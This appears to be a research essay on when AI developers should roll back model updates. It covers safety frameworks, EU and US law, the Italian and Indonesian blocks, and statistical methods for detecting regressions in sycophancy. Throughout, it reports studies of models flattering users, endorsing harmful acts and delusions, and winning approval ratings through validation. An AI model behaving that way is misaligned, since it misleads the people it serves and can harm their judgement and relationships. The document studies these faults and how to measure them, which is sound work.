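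| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Partly, documented "conditions" | No | No figures given | No | Not for withdrawal | Contain if necessary, no deadline | No |
| OpenAI, internal alert rule, August 2026 | Yes, security alerts | Not needed | Yes, likely breach of a critical boundary | 30 minutes | Three named teams | Pause after 30 minutes | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Yes, dangerous capabilities | Partly | In words | No | Chief executive and a responsible officer | Replace with a less capable model, no deadline | Yes, required safeguards in place |
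| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, dangerous capabilities | No | In words | No | Internal governance bodies | No | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, two test scores | Not needed | Yes, but for launch | No | Not for a shutdown | Possible shutdown, no deadline | Partly |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Yes, dangerous capabilities | No | In words | No | Senior executives | Pause, no deadline | Partly, adequate mitigation |

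The column for the observation window is almost empty because the frameworks measure capabilities, such as whether a model can help build a weapon. A developer can test these in a laboratory, without waiting to see how the model behaves in use. A rise in flattery or forgetfulness, however, shows up only over time and across many users.

### Everyday behaviour falls outside

None of these documents sets a limit on sycophancy. OpenAI published the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* nine days before it began to roll out the flattering GPT-4o update, but the framework would not have stopped the update. It covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and this one made GPT-4o more flattering without making it more dangerous in any of the three areas the framework tracks.

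The exclusion is partly deliberate. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Flattery is measurable, but its harm is usually gradual and spread over many people. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria, and left it to other measures, such as the Model Spec and bans on political campaigning. The Model Spec includes a rule against sycophancy but no stated consequence for breaking it.

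Harmful manipulation returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI defines it mainly through influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, in which somebody uses the model to change other people's opinions. A chatbot that tells a user to trust a delusion isn't part of such a campaign. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and hasn't set any risk tiers for it. It says monitoring after deployment may be the best way to deal with manipulation, which would be a good reason to specify what the monitoring has to find before OpenAI acts.

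It is reasonable to leave everyday faults out of a catastrophe framework, but they should then have a separate, lighter rule with its own decision-maker. Covering a chatbot's tone as well as mass death would make the framework harder to use, and the Safety Advisory Group has limited time. But a developer with only a catastrophe framework has no written grounds for rolling back any of the behavioural regressions that have occurred.

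xAI's honesty limit comes nearest to everyday behaviour, because a sycophantic model also abandons what it treats as true when a user pushes. The resemblance is incomplete, since excessive praise need not involve a false statement.

### Commitments that a company can rewrite

The companies write these rules themselves and can change them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework* just after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that it would update the framework before it had such a model, and the additions it described in August, such as the wider monitoring, were stricter than the earlier rules. Revisions often improve a rule, but a company can use the same procedure to loosen one when complying would be hardest.

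The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These restrictions are sensible, but the strength of OpenAI's commitment still depends partly on the least careful company with a comparable model.

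Competitors can also reach opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Both may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards. But customers could not compare the two judgements because there was no common threshold.

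When OpenAI makes material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it presents them to a board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes them with reasons within 30 days of the update. This leaves a useful record but gives the public no advance warning. Under such a rule, a company that had promised to roll back a model if flattery exceeded 5% of conversations could measure 6%, raise the limit to 8% the same day, and tell the public four weeks later. A developer could prevent this by promising to apply a looser limit only to versions it launches after the change.

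Disclosure of incidents has improved more than the rules for withdrawing a model. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that by mid-September 2026 OpenAI had revealed six further safety incidents and was introducing a new internal process for reporting them. Any employee can now propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Disclosure helps even when the company had no fixed condition for rollback, because outsiders can judge a rollback decision only if they know about the fault.

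### What the law requires

European law grants the strongest powers. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. By the Act's definitions, which were written for AI systems in general, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes a system out of service or disables it for those who already have it. The difference is small for a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers but large for a model whose weights people have downloaded. The article does not require the developer to give users an earlier version instead.

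The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Before requiring a measure, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can accept binding commitments instead. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 sets no numerical trigger for a withdrawal order, so the decision depends on the Commission's judgement of the case.

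The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must decide whether a model's systemic (large-scale) risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory must act, and the listed measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Signatories must also record the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risks would fail, and OpenAI's provision comes from this requirement. Companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. Their detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, so one could already contain a precise withdrawal condition without the public knowing.

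California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it can't order a developer to withdraw a model.

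California can penalise a company for failing to follow its own framework. If OpenAI's framework promised to revert, within 24 hours, any model that failed a certain test, the state could penalise it for taking three days. This makes a precise promise more credible, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A law requiring every framework to contain at least one measurable condition for withdrawal would reduce that incentive, because companies could no longer avoid the risk by writing less.

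New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature originally passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on published frameworks and reporting instead.

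These rules all address very serious harm, so a regression in tone or memory will rarely concern the authorities that enforce them. Consumer protection and data protection law cover more of everyday use, and regulators have used general laws like these to remove chatbots from public use.

### Two cases led by regulators

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. These objections had applied since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, so nobody could have predicted the date of the order by tracking a metric.

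The conditions for ChatGPT's return were much more exact. In April the authority gave OpenAI until the end of the month to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data, and ask users to confirm their age. It set later dates for an information campaign and a stronger system of age checks. ChatGPT came back on 28 April. An outsider could check most of these requirements by opening the website. But they told OpenAI which features to install without specifying what those features had to achieve. A box where users declare that they are adults would meet the age-confirmation requirement even if many children ticked it.

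In the second case, in late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same a day later. X first limited image generation to paying users, then announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after accepting that X had added safeguards.

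Here the terms for restoring access to Grok were hardly more precise than the grounds for the block. The harm was clear enough for both governments to act without a threshold, but one would have been useful before lifting the block. Testers could have submitted 1,000 requests to undress people in photographs made for the test, and required Grok to refuse them all. Passing wouldn't have proved the fault was fixed, but the test would have given both sides something to check besides X's description of its own safeguards.

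Indonesia lifted its block on Grok on 1 February on the condition that it could reimpose the block if there were further violations of the rules. X therefore knew before the relaunch who could block the tool and on what grounds. Users of the large chatbots seldom know this about a new version. The ministry didn't say how many violations would lead to a new block.

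## Experiments on measuring behavioural regressions

Indonesia's ministry would have needed a reliable way to count violations before it could set the number that would lead to a new block. Counting is fairly easy for undressed photographs and much harder for flattery. Tests of sycophancy published in 2025 and 2026 are good enough to support a threshold based on the difference between two versions of a model. A developer can put both versions through the same test, with the same wording and the same judge, and act on a large difference. The tests can't yet support a general limit such as "no more than 5% sycophantic answers", because the percentage depends too heavily on the test.

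### How a sycophancy test works

Most tests follow the same steps.

1. Researchers collect prompts that tempt a model to agree, such as a user's one-sided account of a quarrel.
2. The model answers each prompt.
3. A second model, the judge, reads each answer and labels it according to written instructions.
4. The score is the share of answers with the unwanted label.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's community had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts, and across the study they affirmed users' actions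 49% more often than people did.

The Reddit test needs no judge, because the model may only answer that the writer is or isn't at fault. For the other two sets, GPT-4o sorted the answers into four groups: explicit disapproval, explicit approval, implicit approval and neutral. Human checks showed that only the distinction between explicit approval and explicit disapproval was reliable, according to the team's 2025 preprint of the same title. The main score therefore leaves out the other two groups:

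endorsement rate = explicit approvals ÷ (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

This makes the judge more reliable but discards most of the data. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice answers counted. It can also produce a misleading alarm. Suppose a model gives 150 approvals, 150 disapprovals and 700 vaguer answers, for a score of 50%. After an update, half of the disapprovals turn vague and nothing else changes. The score rises to 67%, which suggests that the model approves of more users, when it only disapproves of fewer. That may still be a change for the worse, since people often took neutral replies as approval.

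### Three tests of the same models

If sycophancy were a single quantity, different tests of it would rise and fall together. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three well-known tests on three small open models whose makers had released a copy after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model changes its answer when the user objects, though the paper counted only changes from right to wrong. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model adopts the opinion the user has just expressed. ELEPHANT measures how far the model protects the user's self-image, for instance by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

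The table gives the change in each score in percentage points, calculated from the scores Yang and colleagues report. In instruction training, a model learns to answer requests by imitating examples. Later training includes learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Stage | Model | SycEval | Perez | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | SmolLM3 | −12.5 | +20.4 | +35.4 |
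| Instruction training | OLMo 3 | −17.9 | +8.0 | +31.0 |
| Instruction training | Tülu 3 | −8.1 | +12.7 | +27.0 |
| Later training | SmolLM3 | −10.8 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Later training | OLMo 3 | +7.4 | +13.9 | +2.9 |
| Later training | Tülu 3 | −5.2 | +8.7 | −0.5 |

During instruction training, all three models became less likely to give in to objections and more likely to echo opinions and flatter. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model without instruction training often rambles instead of answering. Later training is closer to an ordinary update, and during it the three test scores moved in the same direction for SmolLM3 and OLMo 3. For Tülu 3, the Perez score rose by almost nine points while another fell by five. If developers reverted any update that added at least five points of sycophancy, they would have reverted Tülu 3's update based on the Perez test but kept it based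 on either of the other two.

Syco-bench divides sycophancy into picking sides, mirroring, attribution bias and accepting delusions. *PARROT* (2025) reports that correlations between these parts are below 0.3, so a model's score on one part explains less than a tenth of the variation in another. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways researchers had measured sycophancy, and complained that none of the research tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, have since built a rating scale with the methods psychologists use to validate questionnaires.

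The simplest response is for the rollback condition to name the test and set a separate limit for each kind of sycophancy the developer cares about. An average of the three would have hidden most of the change in Tülu 3's behaviour.

### Small changes in wording

Editing the prompts in a named test can greatly change its results. SycEval reported that models give in more when the user's objection comes before the answer than when it comes after. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that the two prompts also differed in content. At the two mildest levels of pressure, the early objection named an alternative answer ("I think the answer is…"), while the late one only said that the model was wrong. Adding a named answer to the late objection made models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. With that difference removed, the effect of timing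 reversed in three of the five set-ups tested.

Using identical wording for both versions removes much of this problem, though perhaps not all. Gupta and colleagues also moved the instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question and reworded it slightly. On the same 36 questions, one model then gave in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. Two versions of one chatbot could also react differently to such a detail, so a careful developer would try several wordings before attributing a regression to the update.

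A model that gives in on 20% of tries can score 0% on a test that takes only its most probable answer to each prompt, because that answer may always be one in which it doesn't give in. Gupta and colleagues therefore sampled 20 answers to each prompt.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that under direct questioning, the share of sycophantic turns rose from 22% to 71% over the course of a conversation. Most of the real trouble with GPT-4o came in long conversations, which a test of single replies would not cover. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites Kim and Khashabi's finding that models give in more readily to an objection phrased as ordinary conversation than to one framed as an evaluation task. Tests with an obvious evaluation format may therefore understate sycophancy.

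A model can be right to change its answer, because the user's objection may contain real evidence, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. If a user says "I'm a nurse, and the label gives a lower dose", a sensible adviser would reconsider. SycEval partly addresses this by separating right-to-wrong changes from wrong-to-right ones, but that doesn't work for questions with no known correct answer, such as advice about a divorce.

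### How reliable the judge is

Judge models compare quite well with human annotators, mostly because the annotators don't agree very well with one another either. *FIGS* (2026) measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and larger disagreements lower the score more. On its validation set, human annotators reached 0.60 with one another on sycophancy, while two judge models reached 0.75 and 0.82 against the agreed human score. On new material the judges fell to between 0.63 and 0.68, still about as good as a person. In Gupta and colleagues' check of 48 answers, the judge also matched the majority of four annotators at least as well as the annotators matched each other.

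Extreme cases are easy for judge models to score. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested four judge models on answers written at five levels of validation, from none to grovelling, and their scores rose steadily with the level. Borderline answers cause most of the disagreement. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, four judges all agreed on 70.3% of 300 conversations, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 22%.

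Human and judge ratings can agree poorly on single answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.14 between human and judge ratings of deference across 300 answers, though agreement on the traits it measured improved substantially in comparisons of whole-model averages. A rollback condition also uses averages, which reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't remove a bias that affects every answer.

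The most serious problem arises when a developer tests a judge on data where sycophantic answers are common, then applies it to ordinary traffic, where they may be rare. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that its sycophancy judge had a precision of 83% and a recall of 81% on 50 answers. These rates imply that people had marked 31 of the 50 as failures, and that the judge caught 25 of those and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19, a false positive rate of about 26%.

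Now apply that judge to 1,000 conversations of which 5% are sycophantic. It flags about 40 of the 50 bad ones and 250 of the 950 good ones, and reports a rate of 29%. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the reported rate goes up only to 32%. The developer can correct for this if it knows the judge's errors:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives back the 5%. But if the false positive rate is 24%, the same reported 29% means a true rate of almost 9%, and 19 answers are too few to distinguish 24% from 26%. A developer that wants to set a limit on prevalence has to check its judge on thousands of ordinary conversations. Otherwise, it can only compare two versions and hope that the judge makes the same mistakes on both.

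Updating a judge model can also change its grades. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports results from a task in which models grade how well a passage answers a search query. With the instructions unchanged, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. The newer model applied the instructions differently but was no worse in general. A rollback condition should therefore name the judge's snapshot as well as the test, and the developer should re-score the baseline whenever it has to replace the judge.

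### Why approval can point the wrong way

User ratings would be a much cheaper way to detect regressions than judges if the ratings fell when behaviour got worse. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on how people respond to sycophancy. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted it, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

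Participants who got the approving answers rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live conversations, and 10% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't weaken the effect on their judgement.

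Users click thumbs-up before they find out how the advice works in practice, and other people it affects, such as a friend who never gets an apology, can't rate it. GPT-4o's A/B test had looked good for this reason. OpenAI later conceded, in a statement reproduced by Georgetown Law, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" with the model.

Suppose users approve of 80% of a flattering version's answers about quarrels and 72% of a franker version's. Releasing the flattering version would not trigger a rule to roll back whenever approval falls by five percentage points. If the developer later released the franker version as a fix, the rule would restore the flattering one.

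One weakness of the experiments is that the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have been rejecting a scolding as much as enjoying praise. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used an ordinary chatbot as the baseline instead. Its 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning before making decisions about investments, donations and similar matters. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it favoured the user's leaning. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised that gap to 59 points, and users found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

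The two results are consistent if people like validation only up to a point, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their own finding. Investment decisions may also differ from quarrels because people have more pride at stake in a quarrel. Either way, approval can rise or fall as sycophancy increases, depending on the topic and how sycophantic the model already is. That makes approval a poor measurement for a rollback condition, even if a developer treats higher approval as a warning.

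Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, moved people with opposite leanings closer together because it gave them useful information. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would move people further apart. A high sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself, and a developer might reasonably set a looser limit on sycophancy for investment questions than for conversations with someone in distress.

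Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. In Yang and colleagues' tests, training on preferred answers raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and most of the behaviour was already there after instruction training. These were small models that learned from fixed collections of preferences, so the result is weak evidence about training on live thumbs-up data. But it suggests that a developer that stops using such data would still have to test every update.

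### What developers publish about real use

OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy in live conversations as well as in fixed tests. In early A/B tests, its prevalence was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users than with the older model, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results. This kind of measurement suits a rollback condition because it uses real traffic, compares the two models over the same period and tracks a behaviour instead of a rating. But setting a limit on prevalence requires the absolute level, which these relative figures don't give. A 69% fall could take prevalence from 10% to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%.

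In an October 2025 blog post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of other people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August default model with its 3 October replacement on new test sets, using models as graders. According to the blog post, the share of acceptable answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%, and unacceptable answers in real traffic fell by about 80%.

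Unacceptable answers on the difficult set fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction, which was larger than the reduction in ordinary traffic. Difficult sets are useful for comparing versions because failures are common enough to count, but they don't predict the size of an improvement in ordinary use. Directly measuring something as rare as 0.03% of messages is very hard, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages would produce about 33 false flags for every real case.

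The test also covers only part of the problem. Its main score checks that an answer contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, and an ingratiating answer can still pass. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, found that a judge's verdict on whether a model had refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy scores.

More recent reports are less helpful for estimating how often users encounter a regression. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled challenging requests drawn from production more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but requests chosen for difficulty can't show how common failures are. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 4.5 models, in late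 2025, scored sycophancy in simulated conversations, with one model playing the user and another grading the transcript. These scores allow comparison between versions, but they also don't show how often real users encounter sycophancy.

### Comparing one version with the next

A test can detect a behavioural regression between model versions. Keough gave 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or false agreement to eight Gemini models from three generations, and a judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. Generation 3.0 recovered, but its best model only equalled the best of generation 2.0. A developer that compared each generation only with its predecessor would have recorded 3.0 as a clear improvement and missed that it had only reversed the earlier regression.

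Keough worked alone and used a Gemini model to judge other Gemini models and itself. Three of the five human raters were family members. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, gave scores 0.34 points lower on average. That is nearly half the size of the regression, so switching judges between the two generations could have hidden much of it. However, repeated votes by the Gemini judge reproduced the rise in scores each time.

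In Keough's experiment, a short system prompt instructing the model to put truth before agreement cut the average across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. If that holds in ordinary use, changing the prompt may sometimes be a quicker remedy than restoring an old snapshot, as OpenAI hoped when it patched GPT-4o on a Sunday night.

Averages can also hide regressions, because an update may fix many answers while breaking others. Researchers call it a negative flip when the old version was right and the new one is wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines whether a developer could predict negative flips while the model is running, without knowing the right answer. It covers six updates of small open models, tested on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

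One candidate signal was the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Others compared the two versions, for instance by measuring how much probability the old model gave to the new model's answer. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. The comparisons helped more often with hard mathematics and code, but the best signal also varied from one update to the next. Confidence was much weaker without an answer key to identify the questions the old model had got right. On one large multiple-choice test, it ranked a negative flip above another answer 82% to 85% of the time on those questions and 59% to 63% of the time on all questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

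Sheng and Lu then tried a partial rollback, sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they highlight, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points (about three tasks) on a 164-task programming test. In the other two, the old model got too many of the rerouted requests wrong. A developer would probably do worse, because Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. Partial rollback is still attractive when a fault is confined to a recognisable kind of request, such as emotional conversations, because other requests could still go to the improved version.

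Full rollbacks have the same drawback on a larger scale. When Yu and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 as a grader, 6.7% of judgements went from right to wrong and 21.8% went from wrong to right. (They describe these as shares of the correct judgements, but their accuracy figures fit only if they are shares of all judgements.) A rollback would therefore have repaired about 7 in every 100 judgements and broken about 22. A rollback condition that counted only new errors would have reverted a good update. The condition should also count repairs, unless the new errors are so much more serious than the repaired ones that no number of repairs could make up for them.

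The tool in *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) is the closest this research comes to an automatic rollback condition, but it tests simpler software: text classifiers, which sort sentences into categories such as positive and negative. The tool alters each sentence in a way that shouldn't affect its category, such as adding spaces or a typing error, and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. It uses only sentences that both the old and new versions classify correctly before the change. If the share of unchanged answers falls by more than a set amount from the old version to the new, the tool can block the release.

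In a pilot with three successive updates, Alteron flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 were serious enough to block a release. One update led to a regression that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. Accuracy on the original sentences rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

The same method could check whether the facts a chatbot states change with the user's opinion. But Alteron is a test that new versions must pass before launch, and each version that passes becomes the baseline for the next, so small declines could add up unnoticed. Keeping the first version's results as a second, permanent baseline would solve that with almost no extra work.

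### Detecting unannounced changes from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect an unannounced change to a model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models and to trusted copies of those models. They then used a statistical test to assess whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their best test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the original model.

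Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, so they have to store answers in advance and repeat the same prompts later. The normal variation between runs can be small enough for this to work. When Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash graders three times at the least random setting, accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points, while successive versions often differed by several points. The graders had a narrow task with one-number answers, and free conversation varies much more.

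Recognising a change in a model's behaviour is easier than deciding whether it is a regression. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen sharply between March and June. The test contained only primes. When critics added numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime", whatever the number, so the model had changed but neither version was good at the task.

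Outside tests would also miss many of the documented faults. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so a tester who sent 1,000 requests to that model would have reached the wrong servers about eight times. The Claude Code faults did not affect the API, where such tests are easiest to run. In the ChatGPT app, stored memories, A/B tests and changing system prompts can make ChatGPT behave differently for two accounts on the same day.

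The method may be more useful for checking a rollback than for prompting one. If researchers had stored enough answers from GPT-4o in March 2025, they could have compared them with answers from the model that OpenAI restored on 29 April, and perhaps determined whether users had got back the March version or the November one. A developer could make this comparison much easier by publishing a few hundred prompts with sample answers for each version it might later restore.

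## How alarm rules trade false alarms against delay

Two samples of answers differ a little even when both come from the same version of a model. A developer that reacts to every difference will revert good updates, and one that waits until it is certain will leave users with a bad update for longer. The false alarm rate is how often a rule calls for a rollback when nothing has become worse. The detection delay is the time from the start of a regression until a rule or a person detects it. With a fixed number of scored conversations a day, reducing one usually increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to score more conversations or score them more accurately.

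### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose 5% of the old version's conversations are sycophantic, and the developer wants to know whether an update has raised the share to 10%. It randomly assigns users to the two versions and scores the same number of conversations from each. Before starting, it decides to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally sycophantic, and to require a 90% chance of detecting a real rise to 10% (called 90% power). The test is one-sided, meaning that only an increase in sycophancy can trigger an alarm.

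The standard approximation for the number of conversations per version is:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two prevalences, p₁ and p₂, are 0.05 and 0.10. The value of a is 1.645 because 5% of the bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, and b is 1.282 because 10% lies more than 1.282 above it. The first term is 2.927², or 8.57. The square bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the divisor is 0.05² = 0.0025. The result is about 470 conversations per version.

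Small regressions take many more conversations to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,900 conversations per version. A developer that scores 100 conversations a day from each version would need five days to detect the larger rise and three months to detect the smaller one. Widely used chatbots produce enough conversations for either test in minutes, so their practical limits are the cost of judging the conversations and the privacy rules on reading them.

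The alarm threshold has to be lower than the regression the developer wants to catch. In this example, if the measured rate is 5% for the old version, the test raises an alarm once the new version's measured rate reaches about 7.6%. With a threshold of 10%, the developer would miss a true rise to 10% about half the time, because roughly half of measurements fall below the true value by chance.

The calculation so far assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of sycophantic conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of the others (its specificity). It would then flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% = 7.35% of conversations when the true prevalence is 5%, and 11.7% when it is 10%. The difference between the two measured rates is 4.35 points instead of 5, and it has more random variation, so the developer needs about 780 conversations per version instead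 of 470.

| True rise | Conversations per version, perfect judge | With the imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 470 | 780 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,400 | 4,300 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,900 | 16,200 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 26,000 | 690,000 |

The judge's mistakes less than double the sample needed to detect a change in a common behaviour, but they multiply it by more than 25 for a rare one, because nearly all the flags are then false. If the true prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the prevalence the judge reports rises only from 3.09% to 3.17%. A developer worried about rare but serious behaviour will usually gain more from a better judge than from a larger sample.

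The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same person. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that treating related cases as independent can understate the uncertainty. If each user contributes five conversations with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, from 470 to about 1,030. Scoring only one conversation per user avoids the problem.

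Even a well-designed test can raise many false alarms relative to real ones. Suppose one update in twenty doubles sycophancy. Among 100 updates, the test will catch four or five of the five bad ones and raise a false alarm on about five of the 95 good ones, so an alarm is about as likely to be false as true. If a rollback would cause little disruption, the developer might reasonably act on the alarm anyway. Otherwise, it can respond to the alarm by running a second, larger comparison, which delays the decision somewhat.

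### Checking every day

The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. Suppose the developer scores a fresh batch of conversations every day for two weeks and tests each batch separately. If nothing has changed, the chance of no alarm is 95% on any one day but only 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% over all fourteen days, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%.

Testing a running total of conversations each day carries a somewhat lower risk of a false alarm over two weeks than testing each day's conversations separately, because the tests overlap, but the risk keeps growing as long as testing continues. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated this practice in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, after seeing developers do it at Netflix. They generated 100 pairs of data streams with no real difference and tested each pair after every new observation,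 up to 5,000 per stream. Two ordinary tests, each set to a 5% false alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 pairs.

If the developer knows how many times it will check the data, it can divide the 5% false-alarm risk by that number. Fourteen checks at 0.36% each keep the total risk below 5%, but the critical value a rises from 1.645 to 2.69, and each daily batch has to grow from 470 conversations per version to about 870. This method doesn't work for monitoring with no planned end.

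Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring solve that problem. They set a stricter standard of evidence from the start, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5% however often anyone looks. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed tests of this type for counts of events, which suits flagged conversations well. With two equally large groups of users and no real difference between the versions, each new flag is equally likely to come from either group, like a coin toss. A simple test calculates, after every flag:

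evidence = 2ⁿ × r! × s! ÷ (n + 1)!

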